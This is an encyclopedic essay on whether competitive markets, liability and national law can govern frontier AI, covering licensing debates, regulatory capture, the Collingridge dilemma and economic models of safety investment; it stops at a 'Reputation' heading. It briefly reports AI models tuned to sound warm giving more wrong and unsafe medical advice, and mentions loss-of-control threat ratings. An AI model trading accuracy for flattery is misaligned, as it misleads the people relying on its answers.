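# Whether competitive markets and national law can govern advanced AI adequately

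## The claim and the premises it rests on

AI governance is the laws, institutions and private rules that shape how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of the debate concerns frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best known. Proposals for governing them range from leaving them alone to forbidding their work. The claim that competitive markets and national law can govern advanced AI adequately is near the permissive end of that range. On this view, firms that compete for customers, answer to courts and obey a few light national rules would protect the public well enough. Countries would not need to license AI models or create a new global body to supervise them.

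*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls this "the market answer", in which data, computing power and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are private goods, and the firms that own them govern them. This view has political influence. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a November 2026 commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono observed that members of the new US Congress wanted heavier AI rules, while the administration, which can veto them, still preferred light regulation.

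The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) distinguishes defences of markets based on property rights from those based on consequences. Someone who strictly held the rights-based view would oppose AI regulation even if it worked. The claim that markets can govern AI adequately relies on consequences, so evidence can count against it.

### Three versions

The boldest version of the claim is that existing general law is enough, meaning the rules that bind every business: tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm), contract, fraud and competition law. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, who defends "permissionless innovation". In *Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, Thierer (2025) warned that overzealous regulation could put pressure on American developers. He listed laws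 that already cover AI, including those on deceptive practices, civil rights, product recalls and product defects, along with common-law remedies. The common law also includes the duty of care, which obliges whoever provides a good or service to anticipate and reduce the harm it may do. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* traces that duty back centuries, but also calls for audits and penalties.

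A more cautious version of the claim adds duties to disclose information, report incidents and undergo audits. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) distinguish transparency rules, which make companies publish information, from reporting rules, which make them give more sensitive information to an agency. They estimate that one proposed US reporting rule, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Audits are more burdensome because outsiders must see confidential material, and the paper concedes that they are "not quite as light-touch". Winter and Bullock support all these duties as preparation for stronger rules that may become necessary, which is a weaker position than saying the duties are enough.

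The third version relies on national licensing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved close to this position in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that transparency had been the right policy while the risks were still unclear, but no longer was. He proposed mandatory third-party testing of models above a threshold of computing power, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that failed. Licensing fits a broad reading of the claim because private firms would still compete and the law would still be national.

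Licensing before release does not count as light touch, because the state decides before the public gets the product. Under the other two versions, a developer releases a model on its own judgment and answers for the consequences. *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI* (Bryan and Teodoridis, 2024) lists the basic tools for dealing with harmful innovation: advance restriction, withdrawal from the market, and liability for harm. In principle, any of them can align a firm's incentives with the public's, but a licensing office has to predict harm, whereas a court judges harm that has already happened. Practice in late 2026 is mixed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes state laws built on transparency and incident reporting, while *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished federal framework as de facto licensing.

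### Terms

*Private ordering* means rules that private parties make and enforce through contracts, reputation, standards, insurance and corporate governance. A bank practises private ordering when it refuses to buy an AI system until an outside auditor has tested it. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) groups the main tools as insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence, and cites a projection that demand for reducing AI risk will be worth $276 billion by 2030. Most current risk management is of this kind. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, and that most such initiatives remained voluntary.

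*Light-touch regulation* means general law plus duties to disclose, report and undergo audits, without prior government approval of models. For example, a law that requires a developer to publish its safety plan but lets it decide when to release its model is light-touch. Usage varies. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) endorses a description of the White House's March 2026 framework as light-touch, "grounded in existing legal doctrines, and focused on harms rather than speculative risks", which is closer to general law alone.

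An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. Suppose a developer sells access to a coding model and a customer uses it to break into a hospital's network. The hospital took no part in the sale but bears much of the cost. As an example of a benefit, Bryan and Teodoridis point out that early inventors make later breakthroughs possible without capturing the profit from them. Companies in a market can therefore do too little useful research and take too much risk at the same time, and a rule meant to reduce the risk may also reduce the research.

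A *public good* is something that nobody can stop others from using and that one person can use without leaving less for everyone else. A published method for detecting deception in AI models is an example. Any developer can use it for free, so each has some reason to wait for another to pay for developing it.

*Information asymmetry* exists when one side of a deal knows more than the other. For example, a developer may know that its model failed safety tests when the customer has seen only the advertisement. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), which proposes a commodity market in AI output, classes that output as a credence good, the economists' term for something whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Its remedy is private grading. The state would enforce contracts, punish fraud and supervise the trading venues. As the one addition to ordinary oversight, auditors would inspect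 the grading algorithm and the meter that counts the output, but leave the output itself to the market.

### What economic theory supports

The best formal argument for markets is the first theorem of welfare economics. If certain conditions hold, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient. The conditions are these:

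- People have stable preferences, act rationally on them, and would always like a little more of something.
- A market with a price exists for everything people care about, including protection against future events.
- Everyone has full information about what is on sale.
- No buyer or seller is big enough to set prices.
- Transactions have no external effects.

The proof starts by assuming that another arrangement would make one person better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, the goods that person would receive must cost more than they can afford, or they would have bought them already. Everyone else's goods must cost at least what they spend now. The new arrangement would therefore cost more in total than the economy's resources and output are worth. But firms that maximise profit already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the new arrangement is impossible.

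Each step assumes that a person's welfare depends only on what that person buys. The hospital doesn't fit this assumption, because its loss comes from somebody else's purchase, and nothing in its own spending prevents the loss or makes the developer take account of it. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties could settle such effects among themselves, whoever held the legal rights at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that real bargaining is often very costly among many people with different interests. A developer cannot negotiate in advance with everyone its model might harm.

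Nobody thinks all five conditions hold in any real market, and the dispute over AI is largely about which ones fail, how badly, and what can make up for the failure. In 1986 the economists Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed that competitive outcomes are generally inefficient where markets are incomplete or information is unequal, and that even a government that knew no more than private parties could improve on them. This result helps critics, but it shows only what a government could do. Defenders can cite Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster's 1956 theory of the second best, under which correcting one market failure may make matters worse if another persists. For example, a safety rule could be so expensive that only one developer survived, leaving it without competition. The fair comparison, as the encyclopedia's article recommends, is between a reasonably well-functioning market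 and a reasonably well-functioning bureaucracy.

### What "adequate" means

Efficiency is too narrow a standard, since an outcome can be Pareto efficient while one person owns nearly everything. Four tests provide a fuller standard.

Whoever causes harm to outsiders should pay for it or prevent it. This is the ordinary aim of tort law, and applying it to AI requires no new idea.

The second test concerns catastrophic harm, meaning harm that nobody can undo or that is too large for the party who caused it to pay for. Compensation fails in such cases, so governance passes only if it keeps the risk of them at a level an informed public would accept. That level might not be zero, because delay carries risks too. Winter and Bullock observe that powerful AI might itself prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. The test specifies an informed public because the developers hold most of the evidence.

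Benefits should also spread widely. Amodei worries about an economy stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality, in which the hard problem is "finding a way for everyone to share in the benefits." A defender of markets can fairly answer that taxation should address this, since tax law is national law, but the claim then depends on governments being willing and able to tax the gains.

Finally, both developers and the officials who oversee them must answer for how they use their power. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to restrict Anthropic's newest models, and the company shut off access for all customers to comply. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a critique from opponents of licensing, objected that a few officials had acted on concerns they neither published nor explained. It proposed a statute with clear standards and transparent procedures. The Foundation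 for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly complained that nobody knew what a company had to do to get a licence under the wider federal scheme.

### The eight premises

The case that light-touch governance passes these tests rests on eight premises.

1. **Governments would do worse if they did more.** Officials know too little to choose good rules in advance, and the industry they regulate may come to steer them.
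2. **Customers' demand makes firms supply safety.** Buyers want reliable products and leave suppliers that fail them.
3. **Rivalry does not push firms into risks they would jointly reject.** If arriving first were worth enough, each developer might cut corners that all of them would prefer to keep.
4. **Liability and insurance charge firms for harm to others.** Court awards and premiums turn an outsider's loss into a cost for the firm that caused it.
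5. **Private bodies can write and check good rules.** Standards groups and auditors know the technology and can revise their work faster than a legislature can.
6. **National law reaches the harms that matter.** Courts and agencies can get at the people responsible and their assets, even when a model or an attack crosses a border.
7. **People can correct harms after they appear.** Early failures are visible, and small enough to leave time for a response.
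8. **Markets stay competitive and firms stay subject to law.** Customers keep real alternatives, and no developer becomes too powerful for a government to discipline.

If governments would do worse, light-touch rules may be the best arrangement available and still fail all four tests. To show that they are adequate, a defender also needs the other premises. Some of those can substitute for each other. Strong liability would make up for careless customers, and good auditors would help both customers and courts. If harms prove irreversible, less can make up for that, because lawsuits, lost sales and revised standards mostly come after the damage. Supporters of licensing have usually given up on correction after the fact, at least for the worst risks.

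The claim's plausibility also depends heavily on how capable one expects AI to become. *Radical Optionality* grants that developers have strong reasons to avoid disasters that would ruin their reputations and invite a crackdown. But Winter and Bullock argue that people who trust the market usually do so because they tacitly doubt that AI will become highly capable. Few people would leave the private purchase of nuclear weapons to supply and demand, and they would treat a model of comparable military importance the same way. The analogy is weaker for models whose uses are overwhelmingly civilian, but it suggests that the claim could be right about one generation of models and wrong about the next.

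### The main alternatives

Licensing would keep development in private hands but let a national authority refuse or withdraw permission for a model. Nationalisation would put the most advanced work under state control, as in the "AGI Manhattan Project" that the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner has proposed. A joint international project would have several countries build advanced AI together in one institution, on the model of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. An international agency would leave development where it is and send inspectors to check that states keep to a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this arrangement with the regimes for nuclear and chemical weapons. A halt would stop dangerous development everywhere until researchers knew how to make it safe. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*,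 doubts that a narrower pause on self-improving AI would prohibit anything definite until somebody defines the term.

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, compared several of these paths in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It rated light-touch governance as high risk for misuse and loss of control, and medium risk for war and for locking in a bad regime. It rated a halt as low risk for misuse, loss of control and war, and medium risk for lock-in. The team said light-touch governance would bring economic benefits quickly, provoke other countries less and be easy to implement because it was already the default. It acknowledged that a halt would be hard to achieve. These ratings are the team's judgment and depend heavily on its view that superintelligent AI built in the near term would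 by default escape human control. A reader who finds that unlikely would score the options quite differently.

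## The case that governments would do worse

Government intervention can make matters worse even when a market for AI serves its customers badly and harms bystanders. Economists worked out how this happens long before modern AI, in writing about tin, airlines and trucks. Opponents of AI regulation now rely heavily on their work.

### What officials can know

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the main economic problem is how to use knowledge that nobody has in full. Much of this knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which steamers will sail half-empty, and a factory manager knows which machine stands idle. Such facts change daily, and statistics lose them by lumping together things that differ in location or quality.

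Prices convey the part of local knowledge that other people need. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin disappears or somebody finds a new use for the metal, its price rises. Users economise, makers of substitutes sell more, and the change spreads through the economy, although almost nobody knows what started it and no official has to find out.

Hayek's argument is strong against rules on how people may use AI. If an agency ordered every AI model to refuse questions about drug doses, it would ignore the different needs of nurses, pharmacists and parents, and a hospital that buys a model knows far more about its own wards than the agency does. The argument is weaker against rules on the dangerous abilities of the models themselves. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is largely a scientific question that few people can answer, and Hayek allowed that well-chosen experts may command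 the best scientific knowledge, though somebody must still choose them. Prices also give developers little reason to limit these dangers. When tin becomes scarce, its users economise because they pay more, but a developer whose model makes hospitals easier to attack pays nothing extra until a court or an insurer charges for it.

### Real markets and real governments

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that free enterprise would invest too little in invention, and concluded that the government or another non-profit body should pay for research. Harold Demsetz replied in 1969 that nobody could reach that conclusion by examining the market alone. The Fraser Institute's account of the dispute, *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), compares Arrow to a skating judge who gives the prize to the second contestant after watching only the first. Economists now use the term "nirvana fallacy" for judging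 a real market against an ideal that no real government would deliver.

Demsetz also objected to calling a market inefficient when fixing the problem would cost more than leaving it alone. Miners leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up is too expensive, and he thought some risks might go uninsured for the same reason. He added that officials share the human weaknesses that critics blame markets for. Politicians fear losing office, for example, so they put off useful reforms that would eliminate jobs.

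On this view, someone who proposes a licensing office for AI models has to describe the office that would really exist, including whether it could compete with AI companies for staff, how long its decisions would take, and how it would respond to pressure from a senator. Those who hold this view see the unexplained export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 as a representative example of how a real government behaves.

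The method does not inherently favor markets, however. According to Econlib's *Biography of Harold Demsetz*, Demsetz granted that ideal intervention might improve things but objected that Arrow had not shown that actual intervention would. A defender of markets who lists the failures of governments and then concludes that AI should be left to the market has also examined only one of the alternatives.

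### Whom regulation serves

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. The state has powers to tax and forbid that no company has, so companies try to get it to use them on their behalf. They may seek subsidies, fixed prices or curbs on rival products, but above all they seek control over who may enter the industry, because newcomers would take a share of any subsidy.

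Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since the board's creation in 1938. He also examined the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were good. Together these factors explained about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The first two factors fit his theory well, but the third could just as easily reflect ordinary concern for the roads.

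ProMarket (2021) traces the mechanism to the economist Mancur Olson. A few producers with much to gain can organise easily, while consumers are numerous and poorly informed. If a licensing rule kept out competitors and so raised the price of 100 million AI subscriptions by $1 a month, each customer would pay an extra $12 a year and hardly notice. The licensed developers would together gain $1.2 billion a year and could easily afford to lobby for the rule.

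Economists call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that Stigler's article never used the phrase. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Stigler's Economic Theory of Regulation* objects that Stigler "overclaims" with the words "as a rule". The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version is easier to defend. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains his view that even rules that do good on balance can weaken competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far better than small ones, and many small banks closed under the financial rules the United States adopted in 2010.

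Much of the cost of complying with regulation is fixed, so it burdens small companies more than large ones. If audits and legal work cost every AI developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. The start-up may never launch, and its large rival may benefit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the United States needed a central AI regulator. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, wrote in *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch* that his support was no surprise, since established firms can profit by raising their rivals' costs.

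The regulator could have been useful whatever Altman's motive was, and legislators can also exempt small firms. Stigler's own evidence includes a case in which the government favoured them. When the US limited oil imports in 1959, it gave the smallest refineries quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. The fixed-cost argument is therefore strong against an audit duty that applies to everyone, but much weaker against a rule that covers only the few companies training the largest models.

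### Permission and timing

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) turned these doubts about government into a rule that people should be free by default to try out inventions and business models, and that society should deal with problems if they develop. He contrasted this with the precautionary principle, under which inventors must first prove that their inventions will do no harm. His main reason was that people learn by trial and error, so a policy that guards against every worst case also prevents the best outcomes. For example, he criticized the US Food and Drug Administration for ordering 23andMe in 2013 to stop marketing health information with its $99 home genetic test.

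Thierer wrote that this was "not an absolutist position". He accepted that precaution may sometimes be necessary, but held that whoever wants it must justify it with a rigorous comparison of benefits and costs. An agency that wanted to hold back an AI model would have to provide that justification, and if it had little evidence, the developer could release the model. There is nearly always little evidence about a new model's dangers at first, so in many cases the burden of proof alone would lead to release.

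The British scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that early in a technology's life, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow".

Both sides use this dilemma. Defenders of light regulation stress how little is known about a technology early on. Stout (2025), in *Federal Preemption and AI Regulation*, argues that the best response to such uncertainty is often to wait for more information. Advocates of early rules stress how hard a technology is to control later. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), Thierer objected that these advocates rarely explain what the early controls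 should be, and predicted that society would adapt and "muddle through" as before. People who regard AI as a normal technology find this prediction easier to believe than people who expect sudden leaps. Collingridge himself recommended keeping several options open and preferring decisions that people can correct. For AI, his advice favours having many developers, which suits the market case, but it also counts against releasing anything that cannot be taken back.

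*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, checked the dilemma against forty years of experience and found that it was real but could often be overcome. Governments usually acted late on pollution, but they controlled many kinds of it because the pollutants behaved in familiar ways even when the technology was new. In aviation and nuclear power the risks were hard to calculate, but a limited number of competent organisations ran the equipment and could build in precautions. Diffuse and loosely defined technologies were much harder to manage. AI resembles aviation and nuclear power in that a few companies train the frontier models, but it is also diffuse, because a billion people use them.

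ICLE has a more formal argument for delay. In comments to the White House, ICLE said that waiting has "option value" when regulation imposes costs that nobody can reverse. A simple model shows when this is right. Suppose a rule costs *C*, once and for all, and would prevent a danger that has probability *p* of being real. Waiting a year reveals the truth, but if the danger is real the public suffers harm *D* in the meantime. Acting now costs *C*. Waiting costs *p*(*D* + *C*) on average, because the government then adopts the rule only if it is needed. Waiting is therefore cheaper when

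*pD* < (1 − *p*)*C*.

If the rule costs $1 billion and the danger has a 10% chance of being real, waiting a year is better as long as a real danger would do less than $9 billion of harm in that time. Many kinds of fraud and faulty advice would meet that condition, but an engineered pandemic would not. The model also assumes that a year is enough to learn whether the danger is real and that the rule will be no harder to adopt afterwards, which Collingridge doubted.

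### The argument since 2025

In April 2025 Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, presented most of these ideas to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. Chilson (2025), in *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, cited Stigler, called overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI, and said that only the largest companies could afford to comply with complex and conflicting laws. He counted more than 900 AI bills introduced in state legislatures that year, but did not estimate what they would cost. Chilson asked Congress to override restrictive state laws and to limit developers' liability when other people misuse their models. The second request is in tension with the wider case for markets, which relies on liability to make firms pay for harm.

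ICLE puts more trust in the courts. It argues that a property developer who uses AI to screen out buyers by race already breaks discrimination law, and that fraud committed with ChatGPT is still fraud. ICLE (2025) recommended "strategic forbearance" and named ill-fitting federal rules and a market fragmented by state laws as the main obstacles to useful AI. The following March, ICLE (2026) welcomed the White House's light-touch framework. However, ICLE's *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* concedes that truly novel problems on the scale of existential risk are for Congress to consider. This is an argument against fifty separate state laws, but it leaves open how strict a federal law should be.

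After the midterm elections of November 2026, the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) described a decisive shift in Washington, with Democrats about to take over Congress. Londono of Cato saw the threat of a presidential veto as an opening for a light-touch law that "addresses core concerns without sacrificing AI innovation". Cato's commentary thus accepts that some new legislation could be worthwhile. Its main objection to state laws is duplication. Jennifer Huddleston of Cato, quoted by Truth on the Market, says that state privacy laws follow different models, so a company cannot simply obey the strictest one and may have to repeat its compliance work for each.

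Estimates of the cost are scarce. The largest comes from an interested party, the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, which calculated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. S&P Global (2025) reports that the group expected the savings to come from cheaper procurement and from taxes on an AI-driven productivity boom, so the total depends partly on the size of that boom. Truth on the Market relies on figures for privacy law, citing a 2022 study that found 33% fewer new apps in Europe than expected after the EU's data protection law, and an estimate of $55 billion in compliance costs for California's privacy act. Stigler had cited a smaller but more direct measurement by the economist Robert Gerwig, who found that gas sold across state lines cost 5 to 6% more than gas sold within a state because of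 the expense and delay of federal reviews.

Hemphill's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026* quotes the director of New York University's Center on Technology Policy, who thinks uncertainty about regulation harms innovation more than complicated compliance does. If that is right, a clear federal rule could hurt companies less than several more years of argument about whether to have one.

### Harm prevented, and capture through weak rules

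All these figures measure the downsides of rules and leave out the benefits. The number of missing apps, for example, doesn't include what people gained from better privacy in the apps that remained. To show that governments would do worse, a defender has to compare the harm a rule does with the harm it prevents. Winter and Bullock sketch such a comparison for nuclear energy, where they think overregulation probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths because people went on breathing polluted air. This is the right kind of evidence, but it concerns one industry and a very heavy set of rules. The answer for AI will differ from rule to rule. A licensing system that delayed a valuable medical model by a year would have to prevent far more harm to be worthwhile than a reporting duty that only required a few companies to send an occasional email.

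Capture is also a poor argument for weak rules, because an organised industry may want them. Haven (2026), in *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures*, says that both parties in Congress tend to "cave to the tech industry" because of its money and access and warnings that regulation will hurt the economy and national security. After the Senate rejected a ban on state rules in July 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected big technology companies to keep pressing for freedom from those rules. A federal law that sets low standards and stops states from setting higher ones could benefit a developer as much as a barrier to new rivals would. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered one pending bill the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it "net-negative" because it displaced so much state law.

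Industry support for stronger rules is just as hard to interpret. Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reported that two days after the midterms the industry coalition Chamber of Progress asked Congress to set AI safety standards. Stigler would have suspected a bid to keep out competitors, but companies may also want standards because an accident at one of them would damage them all. The text of a rule, especially whom it shuts out and which other laws it cancels, is better evidence of capture than the list of its supporters.

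Defenders reply that a weak rule does less lasting damage than a powerful agency. Congress can repeal or strengthen a disclosure duty by amending a statute. An agency has staff and a budget, and the firms it licenses may come to like being protected from competitors, so many people have reasons to keep the agency. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines, lasted until 1985. Winter and Bullock, who want the government to prepare for stronger regulation, agree that regulatory regimes are "much stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect".

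This is a good reply in defense of disclosure duties, but it also weakens the case for waiting, since trying a rule that Congress can easily repeal carries little risk. The reply fails for preemption and limits on liability, because while those are in force, states and courts cannot make up for a weak federal rule, and reversing them takes a new act of Congress. A government without an agency also cannot create a competent one quickly. Winter and Bullock estimate that hiring experts and setting up secure testing takes years, and that a government that waits until the dangers are unmistakable will probably have missed the time for a proportionate response.

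## How far customers' demand makes AI safer

If a travel agency's AI chatbot wrongly tells a traveller that a booking is refundable, the agency may have to pay the refund and may lose the customer. A safer AI model saves the agency money, so the agency will pay more for one, and a developer can profit by supplying it. A law firm has the same reason to pay for a model that doesn't leak its files. Customers' demand could therefore make AI safer without any official having to understand travel or law.

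Customers demand safer AI to avoid losses of their own. Their demand therefore does much less to protect a hospital when somebody else uses an AI model to break into its network.

### How demand reaches the developer

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the mechanism as a game between one AI developer and several competing client firms. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each client then bargains with the developer over an access fee, decides how much safety training to add with its own data, and finally chooses how much to sell. Every firm maximises profit and foresees how the others will respond. Only the clients bear the losses when the AI makes a mistake, through penalties or a damaged reputation.

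A client's cost for each unit it sells is

*c* = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *N*)ᵝ

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained AI model, *b* is how expensive the remaining errors are, *k* is the safety data the client adds, and *N* is the developer's contribution. *N* grows more slowly than the developer's spending because general data suit a client's task less well than the client's own data. The exponent β measures how quickly errors decline as data accumulate. Tsoy took the form of the equation from scaling laws, the regular patterns in how AI models improve with more data.

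A client adds data until one more example costs as much as it saves. If λ is the price of an example and *A* is the profit a client loses when its unit cost rises by one, the client stops where

(*k* + *N*)¹⁺ᵝ = β*bA* / λ

If β is 1, for instance, errors that are four times as expensive lead to twice as much safety data. A client adds no data if the developer has already supplied that much.

The developer bargains with each client for a share of what the AI model is worth to that client, so a safer model earns it a higher fee. This gives the developer a reason to make the model safer even though it never pays for the model's mistakes. The same safety training serves every client, so the training becomes more profitable as the number of clients grows. With enough clients, the developer may do all the safety work itself.

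But because the developer gets only a share of what better training saves its clients, it may skip training that would save them more than it costs. Suppose the training would cost the developer $6 million and save its clients $10 million. If bargaining gives the developer half of the savings, it earns only $5 million more, so it doesn't do the training. The clients would all be better off if they jointly paid the missing $1 million, but each of them negotiates alone.

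### What competition among clients adds

Tsoy found that competition generally leads clients to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency whose chatbot makes fewer costly errors can take customers from other agencies, which benefits that agency but not the industry as a whole.

If five clients have moderately similar products (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), β is 1, and the clients do some of the training themselves, the formulas give a level of safety data about 53% above what would be best for industry profit. That is still about 3% below the level that would maximise what Tsoy calls market welfare, which also counts consumers' gains from buying the products. With more than seven such clients, safety data would exceed that level too.

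More competitors don't always bring more safety. In the same example, going from two clients to five reduces the safety data behind each product by about 17%, because each client sells less and has less to gain from a lower unit cost. The result is about competition among travel agencies and is little evidence about competition among AI developers. Tsoy argues that rival developers or open-weight models would lower fees by giving clients a better alternative, but would leave safety investment unchanged. If clients switched to an open-weight model, safety would generally be lower, because no developer would be paying for further training that all clients share. The analysis leaves out any race among developers to be first.

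Tsoy considers remedies a regulator could use, such as setting a minimum safety level for clients' products, auditing the developer against one, raising fines for accidents (which increases *b*), and subsidising safety training. None of these lowers safety in the analysis. However, overly strict standards could make clients give up on AI or drive the developer out of the market, and higher fines also reduce profits. Subsidies cost public money, but a tax on the firms could pay for part of a subsidy to the developer, which would get around the problem that each client negotiates alone. Shifting existing liability from the clients to the developer would change only the fees, since the developer would charge more to cover it.

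The main results assume that all clients have the same costs and the same losses from errors. Tsoy needed this to get a readable formula for the developer's choice, and reports that the broad pattern survives without it. Clients that differ would invest according to their own losses, so a private clinic would probably buy more safety than a maker of party games. More important for AI governance, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the measure of market welfare includes the direct harm that accidents do to consumers only in an extension. The paper is also pure theory, so it shows that demand can support safety but doesn't measure how much safety demand has produced.

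### A weak rule in the wrong place

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a similar supply chain and reaches a less reassuring result. The developer of a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it to a particular use first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer. In the paper's simplest numerical case, revenue equals the final safety level, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

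Without regulation, they split the revenue equally and each contributes 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.50. Each receives half of the 0.50 in revenue and keeps 0.1875 after a cost of 0.0625.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which is below its current level. If the revenue split stays equal, the developer can now contribute nothing, because the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 or leave the market. The specialist stays because it still makes a profit of 0.0049, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245. In the paper, the two parties foresee this and choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer then gets about 88% of the revenue, each contributes 0.245, and the specialist earns no profit.

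| Minimum safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A drop of 0.01 is trivial, but the drop can be larger. If the split stayed equal, a minimum of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38, almost a quarter below the level with no rule. Laufer and colleagues proved that with costs of this shape, some weak rule for specialists alone will reduce safety whenever both parties get part of the revenue.

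Stronger rules for both parties made the product safer and both parties richer. Each would like the other to contribute more, but neither can trust the other's promise to do so. The specialist, for example, moves last and would profit by doing less than it had agreed to do. A legal minimum makes the promises credible. Companies may therefore have a reason to ask for regulation other than keeping out competitors, the motive Stigler suspected.

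Tsoy did not find this backfiring, because the clients in that analysis make up the shortfall when the developer does less, even without a rule. A minimum standard therefore gives the developer no new way to shift work onto them. In the game that Laufer and colleagues studied, an unregulated specialist adds a fixed amount whatever the developer does, and only a rule forces the specialist to do more.

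Which of these is more realistic probably depends on the fault. A travel agency can use its own records to correct an AI model's wrong answers about bookings, and has good reason to. It can do very little about the model's skill at breaking into networks. A policy that regulated only the uses of AI, and not its developers, would therefore protect the hospital poorly.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

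In both analyses, clients know how safe the AI model is. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what can happen when buyers don't know the quality of what they are buying. In one example, the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality and buyers value it 50% more, so trade could benefit everyone. But at a price of 1, owners offer only the cars worth 1 or less to them. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody pays 1. If the price falls, owners withdraw the better of the remaining cars, and the average car is again worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold at any price.

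The market for AI hasn't collapsed, partly because clients can check a lot for themselves. A travel agency can ask a chatbot a thousand questions about bookings before paying for it, but would struggle to find out whether a rare kind of attack could make the chatbot reveal customers' passport numbers. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep private much of what they know about their models' internal test results and the problems that arose in development. They also describe a study in which AI models tuned to sound warm were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were nevertheless similar to those of more reliable models, so a client who chose by friendliness and test scores could easily have bought a less reliable model.

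Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, tested Akerlof's idea on 330 people. Participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and earned money for correct ones. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and lemons were right 15% of the time. Participants who had no information about the systems picked lemons about as often as if they had chosen at random, and their estimates of how many lemons there were did not improve significantly with experience.

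Other participants saw a label showing each system's tested accuracy, which exposed two out of every three lemons. When three of the ten systems were lemons, participants who saw the label got about 1.2 more correct answers per ten decisions. With six lemons they got about 0.8 more, and with nine there was no clear benefit. So even incomplete information helps buyers, unless almost all the products on the market are bad.

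In theory, developers might publish safety information voluntarily. If the safest developer proves its quality, the next safest has a reason to do the same, and so on until buyers can infer that those who disclose nothing are the least safe. Erlei and colleagues object that real sellers publish their flattering results and withhold the others. Independent audits could help if buyers trusted the auditors.

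### Reputation

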